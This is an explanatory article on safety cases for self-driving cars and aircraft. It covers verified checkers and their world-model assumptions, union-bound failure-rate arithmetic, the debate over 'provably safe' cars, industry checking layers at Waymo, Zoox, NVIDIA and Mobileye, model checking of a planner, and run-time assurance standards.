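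Some hazards that the model can't represent may also cause a surprise indirectly. Jha and colleagues mention a June 2020 crash in Taiwan in which a Tesla hit an overturned truck. Even if a detector doesn't recognise such a truck, the truck hides objects behind it that the model predicts the sensors will detect, and their disappearance should cause a large prediction error. But if the model predicts objects but not the road surface, a hole in an empty lane won't cause a surprise until a wheel drops into it.

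## How do the proof and the argument about the model fit together in a safety case?

A safety case joins the proof about a verified checker's model with tests and measurements of how well that model matches the street, making one argument that an outsider can examine. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is true or false, evidence as what establishes facts (a test result, for example), and an argument as the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. Large claims usually rest on smaller ones, so a safety case is shaped like a tree.

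### A small safety case

A safety case might claim that a car does not cause rear-end collisions in its operational design domain, here dry motorways at up to 30 m/s. The car causes such a collision if it drives into a vehicle ahead, unless that vehicle reversed or cut in too late for anyone to react.

| Branch | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proof | Every trajectory that the checker accepts is safe in the world model | Machine-checked proof, review of its definitions, limit on running time |
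| 2. Model | The world model is safely approximate | The evidence for 2a to 2c |
| 2a. Perception | It overstates gaps by at most 1 m and speeds by at most 1 m/s, and loses a vehicle for at most 0.3 s | Recorded drives compared with careful reconstructions |
| 2b. Braking | The car responds within 0.5 s and brakes at 4 m/s² or more | Brake tests, tyre and road measurements |
| 2c. Other drivers | Vehicles ahead brake at no more than 8 m/s² | Traffic data |
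| 3. Fallback | After a rejection, the car carries out its fallback and reaches a safe state | Track tests, deliberately inserted faults, analysis of the brakes |
| 4. Other hazards | Nothing else makes the car drive into a vehicle ahead | Hazard analysis |

The checker's required gap already includes the margins for the errors in 2a.

The argument is divided into cases by what the car is doing when it reaches the vehicle ahead. If it is following an accepted trajectory, that trajectory is safe in the model (branch 1) and therefore on the road (branch 2). If it is carrying out a fallback, branch 3 applies. Branch 4 covers everything else, such as a planner that bypasses the checker.

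Branch 3 also depends on the first two, because the fallback is a trajectory that the checker accepted earlier using the same model. If the model overestimates grip, the plan and the fallback can both fail on the same stretch of road.

For branch 4, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called HAZOP, in which engineers ask what would happen if each output in the system were late, wrong or absent. They also warn about failures in which every component meets its own requirements. For example, the fallback might rely on the electric motor to help slow the car, while the battery software correctly limits motor braking because the battery is full.

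### Removing the second branch

If someone replaced the car's perception software with a program that always reports an empty road, the proof in branch 1 would still be valid, because it covers every possible world model, including an empty one. The fallback would still work too. But the checker would never reject a plan for getting too close to another vehicle, so the car would never use the fallback and would drive into stopped traffic.

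Without branch 2, the safety case for this car would be the same as for one with good perception. The developers would have a valid proof but no grounds for claiming that the car is safe. If they removed branch 1 instead, they would have a good model but no reason to trust the checker's decisions.

Safety engineers often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard diagram format in which a diamond under a claim means that nobody has supported it yet. A developer who has verified only the checker should put a diamond under branch 2.

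### A published example

Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) work through a similar argument about pedestrians in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*. They first use Swedish accident data to set how often an impact would be acceptable. An impact below 10 km/h may happen once in 100,000 hours of driving, and one above 40 km/h once in a billion hours.

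They then assume that a pedestrian appears on a 50 km/h urban road once every 1,000 hours, so 1% of these encounters (1,000 / 100,000) may end in a slow impact.

A limit such as "at most 1%" is hard to handle in a proof about logical formulas, so Krook and colleagues split the claim in two. One part is a proof that there are no impacts if sensing, planning and braking meet certain assumptions, such as that the car never places a pedestrian too far ahead by more than a fixed distance. The other part is evidence that these assumptions fail in no more than 1% of encounters. Developers could allow 0.8% for sensing and 0.1% each for planning and braking. They can test much of the sensing requirement on recorded drives, before the rest of the car exists.

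A limit of 1% is not strict enough for faster impacts. On the same road, an impact above 40 km/h is allowed in only one encounter in a million (1,000 divided by a billion). The proof rules out slow and fast impacts under the same assumptions. If those assumptions fail, an impact could happen at any speed, so the limit of one in a million would apply to all of them. Developers could avoid this by separately proving that fast impacts can't happen even with larger errors. Krook and colleagues say the other speeds have similar branches but don't work them out.

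They also give no evidence for one assumption, that pedestrians move sideways at a speed between 0 and 10. They acknowledge that developers would have to confirm this for real roads. Taken literally, it excludes a pedestrian who turns back halfway across, because that person's speed would be negative. The example uses simple models and arbitrary probabilities to demonstrate the approach, and Krook and colleagues want case studies of complex systems to test it.

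### Adding up the failure rates

The chance that at least one branch fails is at most the sum of each branch's chance of failing. This rule, the union bound, holds even if the failures aren't independent, which is useful here because branch 3 depends on the others.

Suppose the checker wrongly accepts a plan once in a billion hours, the fallback fails once in 100 million hours, and the model contains an unsafe error once in a million hours. Leaving aside branch 4, which would add its own term, the limit is

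```
10^-9 + 10^-8 + 10^-6 = 1.011 * 10^-6 per hour
```

These rates are only illustrative, but they show which improvements matter:

| Change | Total per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 1.011 × 10^-6 |
| The checker never fails | 1.010 × 10^-6 |
| The fallback fails a tenth as often | 1.002 × 10^-6 |
| Unsafe model errors are a tenth as common | 0.111 × 10^-6 |
| The checker has no proof and fails at 10^-5 | 11.01 × 10^-6 |

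A perfect checker reduces the total by 0.1%, so further work on the proof would achieve almost nothing. But the original proof was worth having because, as the last row shows, faults in the checker could be the largest term without it.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a target for self-driving cars of one death per billion miles, or roughly 10^-7 per hour, which is about a tenth of the US rate for human drivers. They doubt this would satisfy the public. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of current traffic deaths, would be a disaster.

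The total of about 10^-6 is ten times their target, but it counts dangerous events, not deaths. If the error is a slightly overstated gap, a crash happens only if the vehicle ahead also brakes very hard. Developers may lower the estimated crash rate to account for this if they have supporting traffic data. They can't do the same when the world model omits a stationary van in the car's lane, because the car will hit the van unless perception finds it in time.

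The fallback's hourly failure rate also depends on how often the car uses it. If the car uses it once every 100 hours, a rate of 10^-8 failures per hour allows one failure in a million uses. At ten uses an hour, the same rate allows one in a billion. A planner that often proposes bad plans therefore requires a more reliable fallback, even though the checker catches every bad plan.

### How a proof can have a failure rate

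A program doesn't wear out, but a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour for a verified checker can express doubt about its proof. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the specification or the proof tools contain a serious mistake, and that such a mistake would cause one wrong acceptance in ten million hours. The expected rate of wrong acceptances is then 1% of 10^-7, or 10^-9 per hour.

Confidence in a design also reduces the amount of testing it needs. Engineers who rely on testing alone can expect a system to run without failure for only about as many hours as it did in testing. Using a method called conservative Bayesian inference, Bloomfield and Rushby report that engineers who are already 95% confident that the system has no faults can expect about ten times as many. For a first year of service with 100,000 hours of operation, 10,000 hours of testing without failure would then be enough to begin.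 Experience from that year supports the next one, when more vehicles are in use.

Philip Koopman, who helped develop the doer and checker pattern, criticises this step-by-step method when it relies on testing alone. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when there are good prior reasons for confidence, but points out that early users take a greater risk. A proof can provide such reasons for confidence in the checker. Bloomfield and Rushby don't think anyone can yet provide them for a neural network, so perception, which needs the most testing, benefits least from this method.

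### Two systems that fail together

Developers could also try to make unsafe model errors rarer by adding a second perception system of a different design. Suppose each system misses one vehicle in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same vehicle once in 100 million cases. But if 1% of the first system's misses also defeat the second, perhaps because of low sun or spray, both miss it about once in a million:

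```
independent:   10^-4 * 10^-4 = 10^-8
1% shared:     10^-4 * 10^-2 = 10^-6
```

The shared failures make the pair of systems a hundred times less reliable. Improving the second system in ordinary conditions wouldn't help, because the shared failures happen in unusual conditions that cause both systems to fail.

Bloomfield and Rushby write that there is no feasible way to confirm independence to the level these calculations need. To justify a joint miss rate of 10^-8, developers have to show that the second system misses at most one in 10,000 of the vehicles that the first one misses. By the 3/p rule, the second system must detect all of 30,000 vehicles that the first one misses. The first system misses one vehicle in 10,000, so the test needs 300 million vehicles, as many as testing the pair directly would take.

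A weaker claim is much easier to support. To show that the systems share no more than 1% of their misses, we need 300 misses, which means observing about 3 million vehicles. That result would justify a joint miss rate of 10^-6.

We also have good reason to expect shared failures, because some situations are hard for any system. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a crash in San Francisco in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless Cruise taxi, which then dragged the victim several yards. They doubt that any set of test cases would have included this.

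A second system can still be useful if the safety case relies on it for less. Nuclear power stations have a control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system that engineers have assured to a very high standard. The safety case relies on the shutdown system. The limitation system only has to make shutdowns less frequent, and modest evidence is enough to show that. The learned guard that Bloomfield and Rushby would place ahead of a car's emergency brake could have the same limited role, but the brake would still have to protect against the relevant hazards.

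### Testing the claims in service

Even a well-supported claim can become false after the car enters service, because sensors get dirty, software changes and people start using new kinds of vehicle. Developers can monitor the claims with safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold that shows whether a claim still holds. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) notes a recommendation to attach these indicators to individual claims in a safety case, to test the assumptions behind the case.

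In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a car must not hit pedestrians, and a supporting claim is that it stays at least one metre away from them. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be faulty or dirty. If the whole fleet often does, the design or the safety case may be wrong.

The small safety case could use these indicators:

| Claim | Indicator |
|---|---|
| 1. Proof | A slower, separate program rejects a plan that the checker accepted |
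| 2a. Perception | Later readings show that the car overstated a gap by more than 1 m |
| 2b. Braking | The car slows less than the model predicted |
| 2c. Other drivers | A vehicle ahead brakes at more than 8 m/s² |
| 3. Fallback | The car starts its fallback late, or uses it more often than expected |

These events are useful because they are much more common than crashes. The fleet of a thousand cars in the earlier example runs for about 730,000 hours a month. At one unsafe model error per million hours, the developer would see fewer than one a month and couldn't tell whether the rate had doubled. If the cars overstated a gap by more than 1 m once in 1,000 hours, there would be about 730 cases a month, and a doubling to 1,460 would be obvious within days. Most of the 730 would be harmless, but each one would break the limit in 2a, so the developer would have to widen the margin or show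 why the error couldn't affect an accepted plan.

The perception indicator misses objects that the car never detects and passes without a collision. It can record late detections, because when a van appears in the model, the car can work out that the van must already have been in view for several seconds. To find objects that were never detected, developers need another source, such as human review of recordings.

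Commercial aviation has a similar system. Operators report incidents, investigators look for the causes, and the US regulator can order repairs or ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect.

### What standards and regulators require

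UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases for vehicles that operate without human supervision. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers how to build and evaluate the safety argument, including the vehicle's ability to interpret its surroundings. The standard has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. So a company that follows it has to keep testing its assumptions after the vehicle is on the road. The company doesn't have to pay an outside assessor, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*.

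Two older standards cover parts of the same argument. ISO 26262 deals with hardware and software failures, such as a fault in the checker's code. ISO 21448 deals with systems that are unsafe even though nothing has broken, such as a neural network that misses a white van. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that these two are insufficient for the higher levels of automation and that UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083 cover what they leave out. Krook and colleagues add that ISO 26262 recommends formal methods for software design but gives no advice on using them for a whole vehicle interacting with traffic, which is the level at which a proof about trajectories has to fit into the safety case.

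Governments have moved in the same direction. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The two sets of rules are a Global Technical Regulation, which offers countries a framework for their own rules, and UN Regulation 185, which covers vehicle approval.

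UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They also need an audited safety management system, credible test tools, a device that records safety data, and continuous monitoring after the vehicles enter service. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, Japan's representative explained during the drafting that the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

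This approach suits a conditional guarantee, because no single test could establish that a world model is accurate enough. The outcome also depends on how well the authorities examine each argument. The standard of "no unreasonable risk" does not specify a failure rate, so two manufacturers could submit safety cases with very different assumptions about perception.

Officials are still working on what counts as good evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal from June that would require manufacturers to state the limitations of each set of simulation tools and describe how a vehicle responds to failures, including its fallback and any redundant systems. An overview from 2 October, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes safety cases and generating evidence among the topics that need more work in the next phase, planned for 2026 to 2028.

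### The argument over "provably safe" cars

In 2024, David Manheim's essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* started a debate on the forum LessWrong about how much a proof can contribute. His design combines provable RSS code that restricts the learned driver, a verified operating-system core, and sensors with known failure rates. He wants to show only that such a car wouldn't cause accidents, and doesn't claim to solve AI safety in general.

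The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich replied that this is standard safety engineering, which works well for known hazards and for components such as brakes and engines. Perception is harder, because the car has to recognise when it is seeing something unlike its training data, and he thinks nobody can guarantee that it will. He adds that the movements of toddlers, deer, kangaroos and new kinds of personal transport are hard to predict. He concludes that "safety in an open world cannot be proved."

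Dietterich is right about perception. A sensor's failure rate covers only part of claim 2a, so the claim needs more support even if estimating engineering reliability is a solved problem, as Manheim describes it, apart from deliberate attacks. In the Tempe crash, the sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact, but the software failed to predict her path.

His conclusion is also correct for branch 2 as a whole, and Manheim accepts it as a general statement. But a safety case needs evidence that dangerous errors are rare enough, not a proof for every branch, and aircraft makers already combine analysis and testing in this way. Dietterich also says that proving safety would take perfect knowledge of the system's own uncertainty, but imperfect knowledge can be enough for a checker if its errors are on the safe side. Certified control, for instance, can stop for an obstacle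 that no network has recognised, although Dietterich's point about prediction still applies to moving road users.

Manheim mainly answers that Dietterich has added a difficult problem to a manageable one. He compares it to secure software, where a proof that rules out certain attacks is worthwhile even though criminals can still trick people into revealing their passwords. The comparison works for branch 1 but less well for the whole car, because a car that fails to detect a stopped van and hits it has caused the accident. Limiting the claim to accidents the car causes excludes many mistakes by other people, but not the car's own perception errors. Manheim's claim allows for them only by assuming that the sensors are correct, and "sensors" then has to include the neural networks that interpret their output.

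The critic Manheim calls Oliver, who pointed out that real pedestrians don't follow RSS, also objected that the rules are far too simple to describe safe driving and don't mention pedestrians. The rules do mention pedestrians, as another reader found in the published summary, and the original paper has formulas for them. Oliver then called that treatment very brief and made the better argument that the proof covers a simplified world and the hard part is applying it to real roads. His examples included slippery roads and a car that misinterprets the road layout. Manheim answered that ordinary engineering analysis covers grip and braking. It is reasonable to handle those that way, but someone still has to do the analysis and include the result in branch 2.

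One reader also objected that the code restricting the neural network would either block so many actions that the car couldn't drive well, or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim replied that most of the rules only require the code to limit the car's speed, which is easy to check. The recorded drives in Munich support him on the first point, since Pek and Althoff's software accepted 98.4% of plans even on the drive with the most rejections. But the reader is right that nobody can prove an action safe on the road, because the code can prove it safe only in the model.

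Someone else asked who causes a crash on an icy road that the city could have salted earlier. RSS gives a definite answer only for situations its formulas cover. A safety case should therefore define "cause" in its main claim, as the small example does. The developer should also report collisions outside that definition. Otherwise, a car could have a valid safety case and still be involved in many crashes.

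Dietterich also argued that people have to maintain safety after a system enters service, and that budget cuts and staff turnover are often the biggest threat. Manheim agrees that this matters but wants to keep it separate from the narrower problem. That is sensible for the proof, which doesn't depend on staffing. But losing staff can weaken the safety case, because its indicators are useful only if someone investigates them. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, argue that some uncertainty will always remain in the case for an autonomous system, so developers have to keep revising it.

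Manheim and Dietterich ended up nearly agreeing. Dietterich suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning that the proof holds if the stated assumptions do, and Manheim changed the title of his essay to match. Dietterich also proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. By that measure, a new proof of the same distance rule would be little progress, while a checker that no longer relies on a neural network to find stationary obstacles would be substantial progress.

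## What do systems in use actually check?

Companies that put automated vehicles on public roads also place a checking layer behind the planner. Waymo, Zoox, NVIDIA and Mobileye have each described one, but their accounts include no proof that the checking code is correct. Some of these layers use machine learning, which most designs in the research literature avoid.

### Waymo's validation layer

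In Waymo's driverless taxis, a generative machine-learning model proposes trajectories and a separate onboard layer verifies them, according to Waymo's December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. Waymo's August 2026 *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* adds that the layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

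The August post also calls the layer "AI-based". The layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning (learning from rewards and penalties) and reasoning inspired by generative AI. So it does the same job as a verified checker, but it isn't a small program that someone has proved correct. Waymo's two posts give no formal specification, no code size, and no figures for how often the layer accepts a dangerous plan or rejects a safe one.

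How much this matters depends on which part is learned. If neural networks only supply the world model and ordinary code checks the trajectory against it, engineers could still prove that every accepted trajectory is safe in the model. If a network decides whether to accept the trajectory, even that proof would have to be about a network, and engineers would have to rely mainly on testing. Waymo hasn't said which design it uses.

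A learned layer might detect that a plan would block an ambulance or ignore a police officer's hand signals, which is hard to express as a distance rule. Engineers could also use a learned layer for harms of this kind alongside a small proved checker for collisions.

The December post suggests that the layer shares some information with the driving software, although Waymo describes the layer as independent. The part of Waymo's model that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". Waymo doesn't mention a second perception system for the layer, so the layer and the driving software may miss the same objects.

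### What a single network leaves out

The parts of Waymo's model exchange information mainly through embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning develops during training. The model also produces an explicit list of objects, their attributes, and road elements such as lanes. Waymo says it keeps these explicit outputs because they allow safety checks while the car is driving, make simulation more efficient, and provide clear feedback for training and evaluation.

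A pure end-to-end system has no such list. One network turns camera images into steering commands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety requirements concern objects and how they move, not pixels or the numbers inside a network. The following-distance formula, for example, needs the gap to the car ahead and both cars' speeds. The network may represent all three somewhere, but nobody can specify where the checker should read them.

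The lack of a trajectory is a smaller problem than the lack of a world model. A checker could take the network's next steering and acceleration command, calculate where the car would be one cycle later, and test whether a safe fallback exists from there. Pek and Althoff's method needs no more than that from the planner. But testing the fallback also requires the positions of other road users, so the checker still needs a world model.

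Developers can keep end-to-end training and add outputs that people can read. GM's *Compound AI* describes perception software that produces maps and object tracks, which both the planner and the guardrails can use. The checker can test plans against these outputs, but they may not match the information that the planner uses. For example, the planner's embeddings might represent a cyclist who is missing from the object tracks. The planner would then steer around the cyclist, but if it later chose a plan that came too close, the checker would not detect the problem.

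Zheng and colleagues therefore want each entry in the list to include an estimate of its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is reliable. They also want perception software to report "unknown" when it can't interpret something. A checker could use this information to widen its margins, provided the uncertainty estimates are accurate.

Companies disagree about whether end-to-end driving needs these additions. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. The article names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end networks. It also notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with Waymo's long head start, and that Waymo's experience doesn't settle the debate. Waymo's August post gives no measurements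 comparing the two designs.

Mobileye objects more specifically that a network trained on human driving can learn common mistakes, such as rolling past a stop sign. A checker could catch this mistake with a simple rule that the car's speed must reach zero before the line, but it would still need accurate information about whether there is a stop sign and where the line is.

### Zoox's separate perception

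Zoox, which builds its own driverless taxis, has a collision checker that checks the main system's planned trajectory using "its own perception and algorithms", then decides whether to intervene. CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026) reprints this explanation from the company.

Zoox's layer could detect a van that the main perception software has missed. It also checks the plan itself, so it could reject a plan to drive into an obstacle that both it and the main software had detected. The guard in Perception Simplex wouldn't brake in that case, because it brakes only for obstacles that the main software hasn't reported.

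The second perception system uses some machine learning. A 2024 job notice from Zoox, *Senior Software Engineer*, describes a combination of deep learning and "geometric, interpretable algorithms" that looks for near-collisions along the car's intended path. The software processes raw data from the vehicle's sensors, so glare or dirt on those sensors could cause both systems to fail. Zoox hasn't published how often both systems miss the same object.

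*Collision Avoidance System With Trajectory Validation* (King, Packer and colleagues, 2022), a Zoox patent application, also describes a secondary system that validates the primary one and can control the vehicle to avoid a collision. The application is evidence that engineers designed such a system, but not that the taxis use that exact version.

### NVIDIA's parallel stack

NVIDIA sells driving software to carmakers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described its Alpamayo model as trained "from camera-in to actuation-out" (quoted in Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI*, 2026). NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing the model with independent safety checks.

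NVIDIA says the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses an end-to-end network for most of the driving and a "parallel classical safety stack" that limits the network. This is a level 2 system, so a human driver has to supervise it at all times. A diagram in NVIDIA's product brief for Halos, its safety system, shows a similar arrangement in which the car carries out either a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan.

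NVIDIA describes the guardrails as "deterministic, rule-based functions", which is closer to a provable checker than what Waymo describes. However, these functions also include perception of the surroundings, and a fixed, simple rule can still depend on a list of objects that comes from a neural network.

NVIDIA has also published a mathematical method called the Safety Force Field. It calculates a set of acceptable actions that never create a dangerous situation or make one worse, and developers can add it to any planner. According to NVIDIA, no collisions would happen if everyone in traffic had this guarantee, a claim much like the one made for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The method starts from the vehicle's own understanding of its surroundings, so this guarantee also depends on that understanding being correct. NVIDIA's announcement of the CLA software doesn't mention the method.

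### Mobileye's guardian

In late 2024, Mobileye described a three-part design for its planned driverless systems. The Primary produces a trajectory, the Guardian checks whether it is safe and feasible, and the Fallback produces an alternative for the car to use if the first trajectory fails that check.

The Guardian can also check the world model. In Mobileye's slides, the Primary predicts where the lane is and the Guardian checks whether the prediction is valid. An error here could make the distance rules compare the car with the wrong vehicle.

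Three systems can vote on a yes-or-no question such as whether to brake, but they may give three different answers about the shape of a lane. Mobileye's theorem states that its design is about as reliable as a majority vote. If each part is wrong with probability `e`, and the failures are independent, the combination gives a wrong result in three situations:

- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian wrongly approves it.
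- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian rejects it, but the Fallback is wrong too.
- The Primary is right but the Guardian wrongly rejects it, and the Fallback is wrong.

Adding the probabilities gives

```
e^2 + e^2*(1 - e) + e^2*(1 - e) = 3*e^2 - 2*e^3
```

which is exactly the figure for a majority vote of three. If each part is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the combination is wrong about three times in a million. But if the Guardian also makes a mistake in 1% of the cases where the Primary is wrong, the total rises to about 12 in a million.

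The theorem is about redundancy and doesn't show that the Guardian's code is correct. Its main assumption is independence, which Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can confirm to the level needed. Mobileye has a proof of its driving rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but that proof doesn't cover the software that applies them.

| Company | What the layer checks | Is the checker learned? | World model | Published proof |
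|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Every proposed trajectory | At least partly | Appears to share outputs with the driving model | None |
| Zoox | The planned trajectory | Its perception is, in part | Its own | None |
| NVIDIA | The end-to-end model's plan | Rules are fixed, perception unclear | A parallel stack | A mathematical method, but not the code |
| Mobileye | The Primary's trajectory or lane prediction | Not stated | Not stated in detail | Driving rules and redundancy, but not the code |

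### What outsiders have checked

Most of these descriptions come from the companies, and the available outside evidence usually concerns something other than the checker.

NVIDIA cites certified development processes and independent assessments of parts of Halos. It says its operating system meets the strictest level of ISO 26262. This matters because a checker needs a reliable computer, but it doesn't make the checker's rules right. The CLA also received five stars from Euro NCAP, partly for its collision-avoidance features. That rating comes from outside NVIDIA, but it covers the whole car's performance in a set of tests.

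Waymo claims a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. This figure is for the whole car, so we can't tell from it whether the planner rarely proposes dangerous trajectories or the validation layer catches many of them.

Zoox estimates its crash risk by combining simulations and road data, and compares the result with human crash statistics for similar roads. The company told Axios (*How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, 2026) that 3 million miles of driving had given it "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That distance can test predictions about minor collisions, which are fairly common, but it provides almost no evidence about deaths. At the US rate of roughly one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.03 deaths over the same distance. According to Axios, the framework is Zoox's own method and not an independent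 certification.

Zoox published the framework three weeks after it recalled all its robotaxis, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). A 2026 recall report filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, covers 105 Zoox vehicles whose software might not detect heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes. This is a gap in the world model, but a collision checker might not have helped even if the world model had included the smoke. A car can drive through smoke safely unless the smoke hides something dangerous, so the checker would also need a rule about visibility.

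Earlier filings show that unnecessary braking can lead to rear-end collisions. In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox test vehicles that had braked too hard, according to a chronology Zoox sent to NHTSA. One vehicle had braked for a cyclist beside it, and the other had wrongly predicted a collision. Zoox changed the software and argued that neither fault posed an unreasonable risk, but voluntarily filed a recall notice in March 2025. The chronology doesn't identify which part of the software triggered the braking, so it isn't evidence against the collision checker in particular.

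Researchers can measure how much a checking layer contributes by running the same planner with and without it. *SafetyNet* (2021) did this in simulation, using a planner trained on 300 hours of driving and a layer that replaces unsafe trajectories with a fallback.

| Measure | Change with the layer switched on |
|---|---|
| Collisions | 95% fewer |
| Close calls | 40% fewer |
| Uncomfortable braking | 92% less |
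| Overly passive driving | 29.5% more |

Collisions stayed close to zero even with less well-trained planners, which is good evidence that the layer was responsible. The layer still missed a case where the car drove close to the dividing line and an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. Waymo and Zoox could publish the same comparison without revealing their code.

### Checking a planner before release

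Engineers can also look for dangerous decisions before the software reaches a car. In 2024, a team at the Automated Driving Alliance, a joint project of the supplier Bosch and Volkswagen's software company Cariad, reported looking for them in a motorway planner under development. The planner chooses manoeuvres such as lane changes. The part the team examined has more than 1,000 lines of C++.

The team used model checking, in which a program searches everything a model can do for violations of a rule. Here the rule was that the automated car must never run into a car in front. Their tool automatically translated the planner's code into a model and connected it to a model of a three-lane motorway. Once a second, each other car could choose any whole-number acceleration from -8 to 6 m/s², and could start or abandon a lane change. The team excluded behaviour so extreme that the automated car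 couldn't have avoided a crash by braking immediately in its lane.

The search found two serious faults:

- **A hidden car ahead.** For each lane, the planner considered only the nearest vehicle in front. When that vehicle moved out of the lane, the planner treated the road as clearing and accelerated, although a car further ahead was braking hard.
- **Two cars merging.** The planner looked only at its own lane and the ones next to it. It began moving into the middle lane while another car was entering from the far side.

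The team confirmed both cases by replaying them in a simulator with the full driving software. They acknowledge that ordinary testing could have found the same faults, but with considerably more effort.

A checker in the car would have to reject each dangerous plan as it appeared, whereas the model checker let developers correct the cause. The in-car checker might also have missed the hidden car. Perception could have detected both vehicles, but the planner's data format had room for only the nearest one, so a checker that used the same format would have had the same gap in its world model.

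The search was fast enough for regular use. The team considered two minutes acceptable for each code change, four hours for an overnight run, and five days or more for a release. The search could find faults with up to ten other cars. Proving that there were no faults was harder and worked with up to about four. The team obtained such a proof only for a simplified planner of about 100 lines, after correcting its two faults.

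Even that proof assumes perfect sensors and one-second steps, and the team says its implications for a real car are unclear. They also consider the method impractical for most neural-network planners. A runtime checker doesn't have this limitation, because it never examines the planner's code.

### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aviation has a standard for putting a checker around software that nobody can fully verify. ASTM International, a standards organisation, issued ASTM F3269 in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to other aircraft systems. The standard is essentially a version of the Simplex architecture for certification, with a recovery function that might level the wings, climb or fly in a holding pattern.

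Developers have to assure the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to a level that matches the hazard. They can then accept weaker evidence for the complex software, possibly using machine learning, that normally flies the aircraft. They also have to justify the limits and the data that the monitor receives, so following the standard doesn't by itself prove an aircraft is safe.

NASA's DAIDALUS is verified software that helps an unmanned aircraft stay "well clear" of other traffic, which pilots on board traditionally do by looking out of the window. It uses the positions and velocities of the aircraft to calculate which headings, speeds and altitudes would bring them too close. It gives these ranges to a remote pilot or an autopilot, so it checks possible manoeuvres instead of one finished trajectory.

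The usual definition of "too close" for large unmanned aircraft combines distance and time. The vertical separation must be less than 450 feet (137 m). In addition, the aircraft must either be within a horizontal distance `D` of 4,000 feet (1,219 m), or be on course to pass within that distance with

```
(r^2 - D^2)/(r*c) <= 35 seconds
```

where `r` is their horizontal distance and `c` is how fast it is shrinking. Two aircraft that approach head-on at a combined 150 m/s reach this limit when they are about 5.5 km apart, 37 seconds before they would meet.

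NASA researchers proved the core algorithms correct in PVS, a proof assistant. They then tested the Java and C++ programs by comparing their results with those of the verified algorithms. Unlike VeriPhy's, the proof therefore does not cover the running code. The calculation assumes that other aircraft keep flying straight at their current speed. A sudden turn breaks this assumption, but the large distances usually leave time for DAIDALUS to calculate again.

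The world model is easier to justify than a car's because many aircraft broadcast their own position, which they get from satellite navigation, so the receiving aircraft doesn't need a neural network to recognise them. The broadcast also includes a measure of the position's accuracy. Where US rules require these broadcasts, the position must normally be accurate to within 0.05 nautical miles (93 m) with 95% probability, which is less than a tenth of the 1,219 m limit.

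But satellite interference can affect many aircraft at once, and some gliders, light aircraft and drones don't broadcast at all. An unmanned aircraft needs radar or cameras to detect those, and its developers need evidence of how often these sensors miss something.
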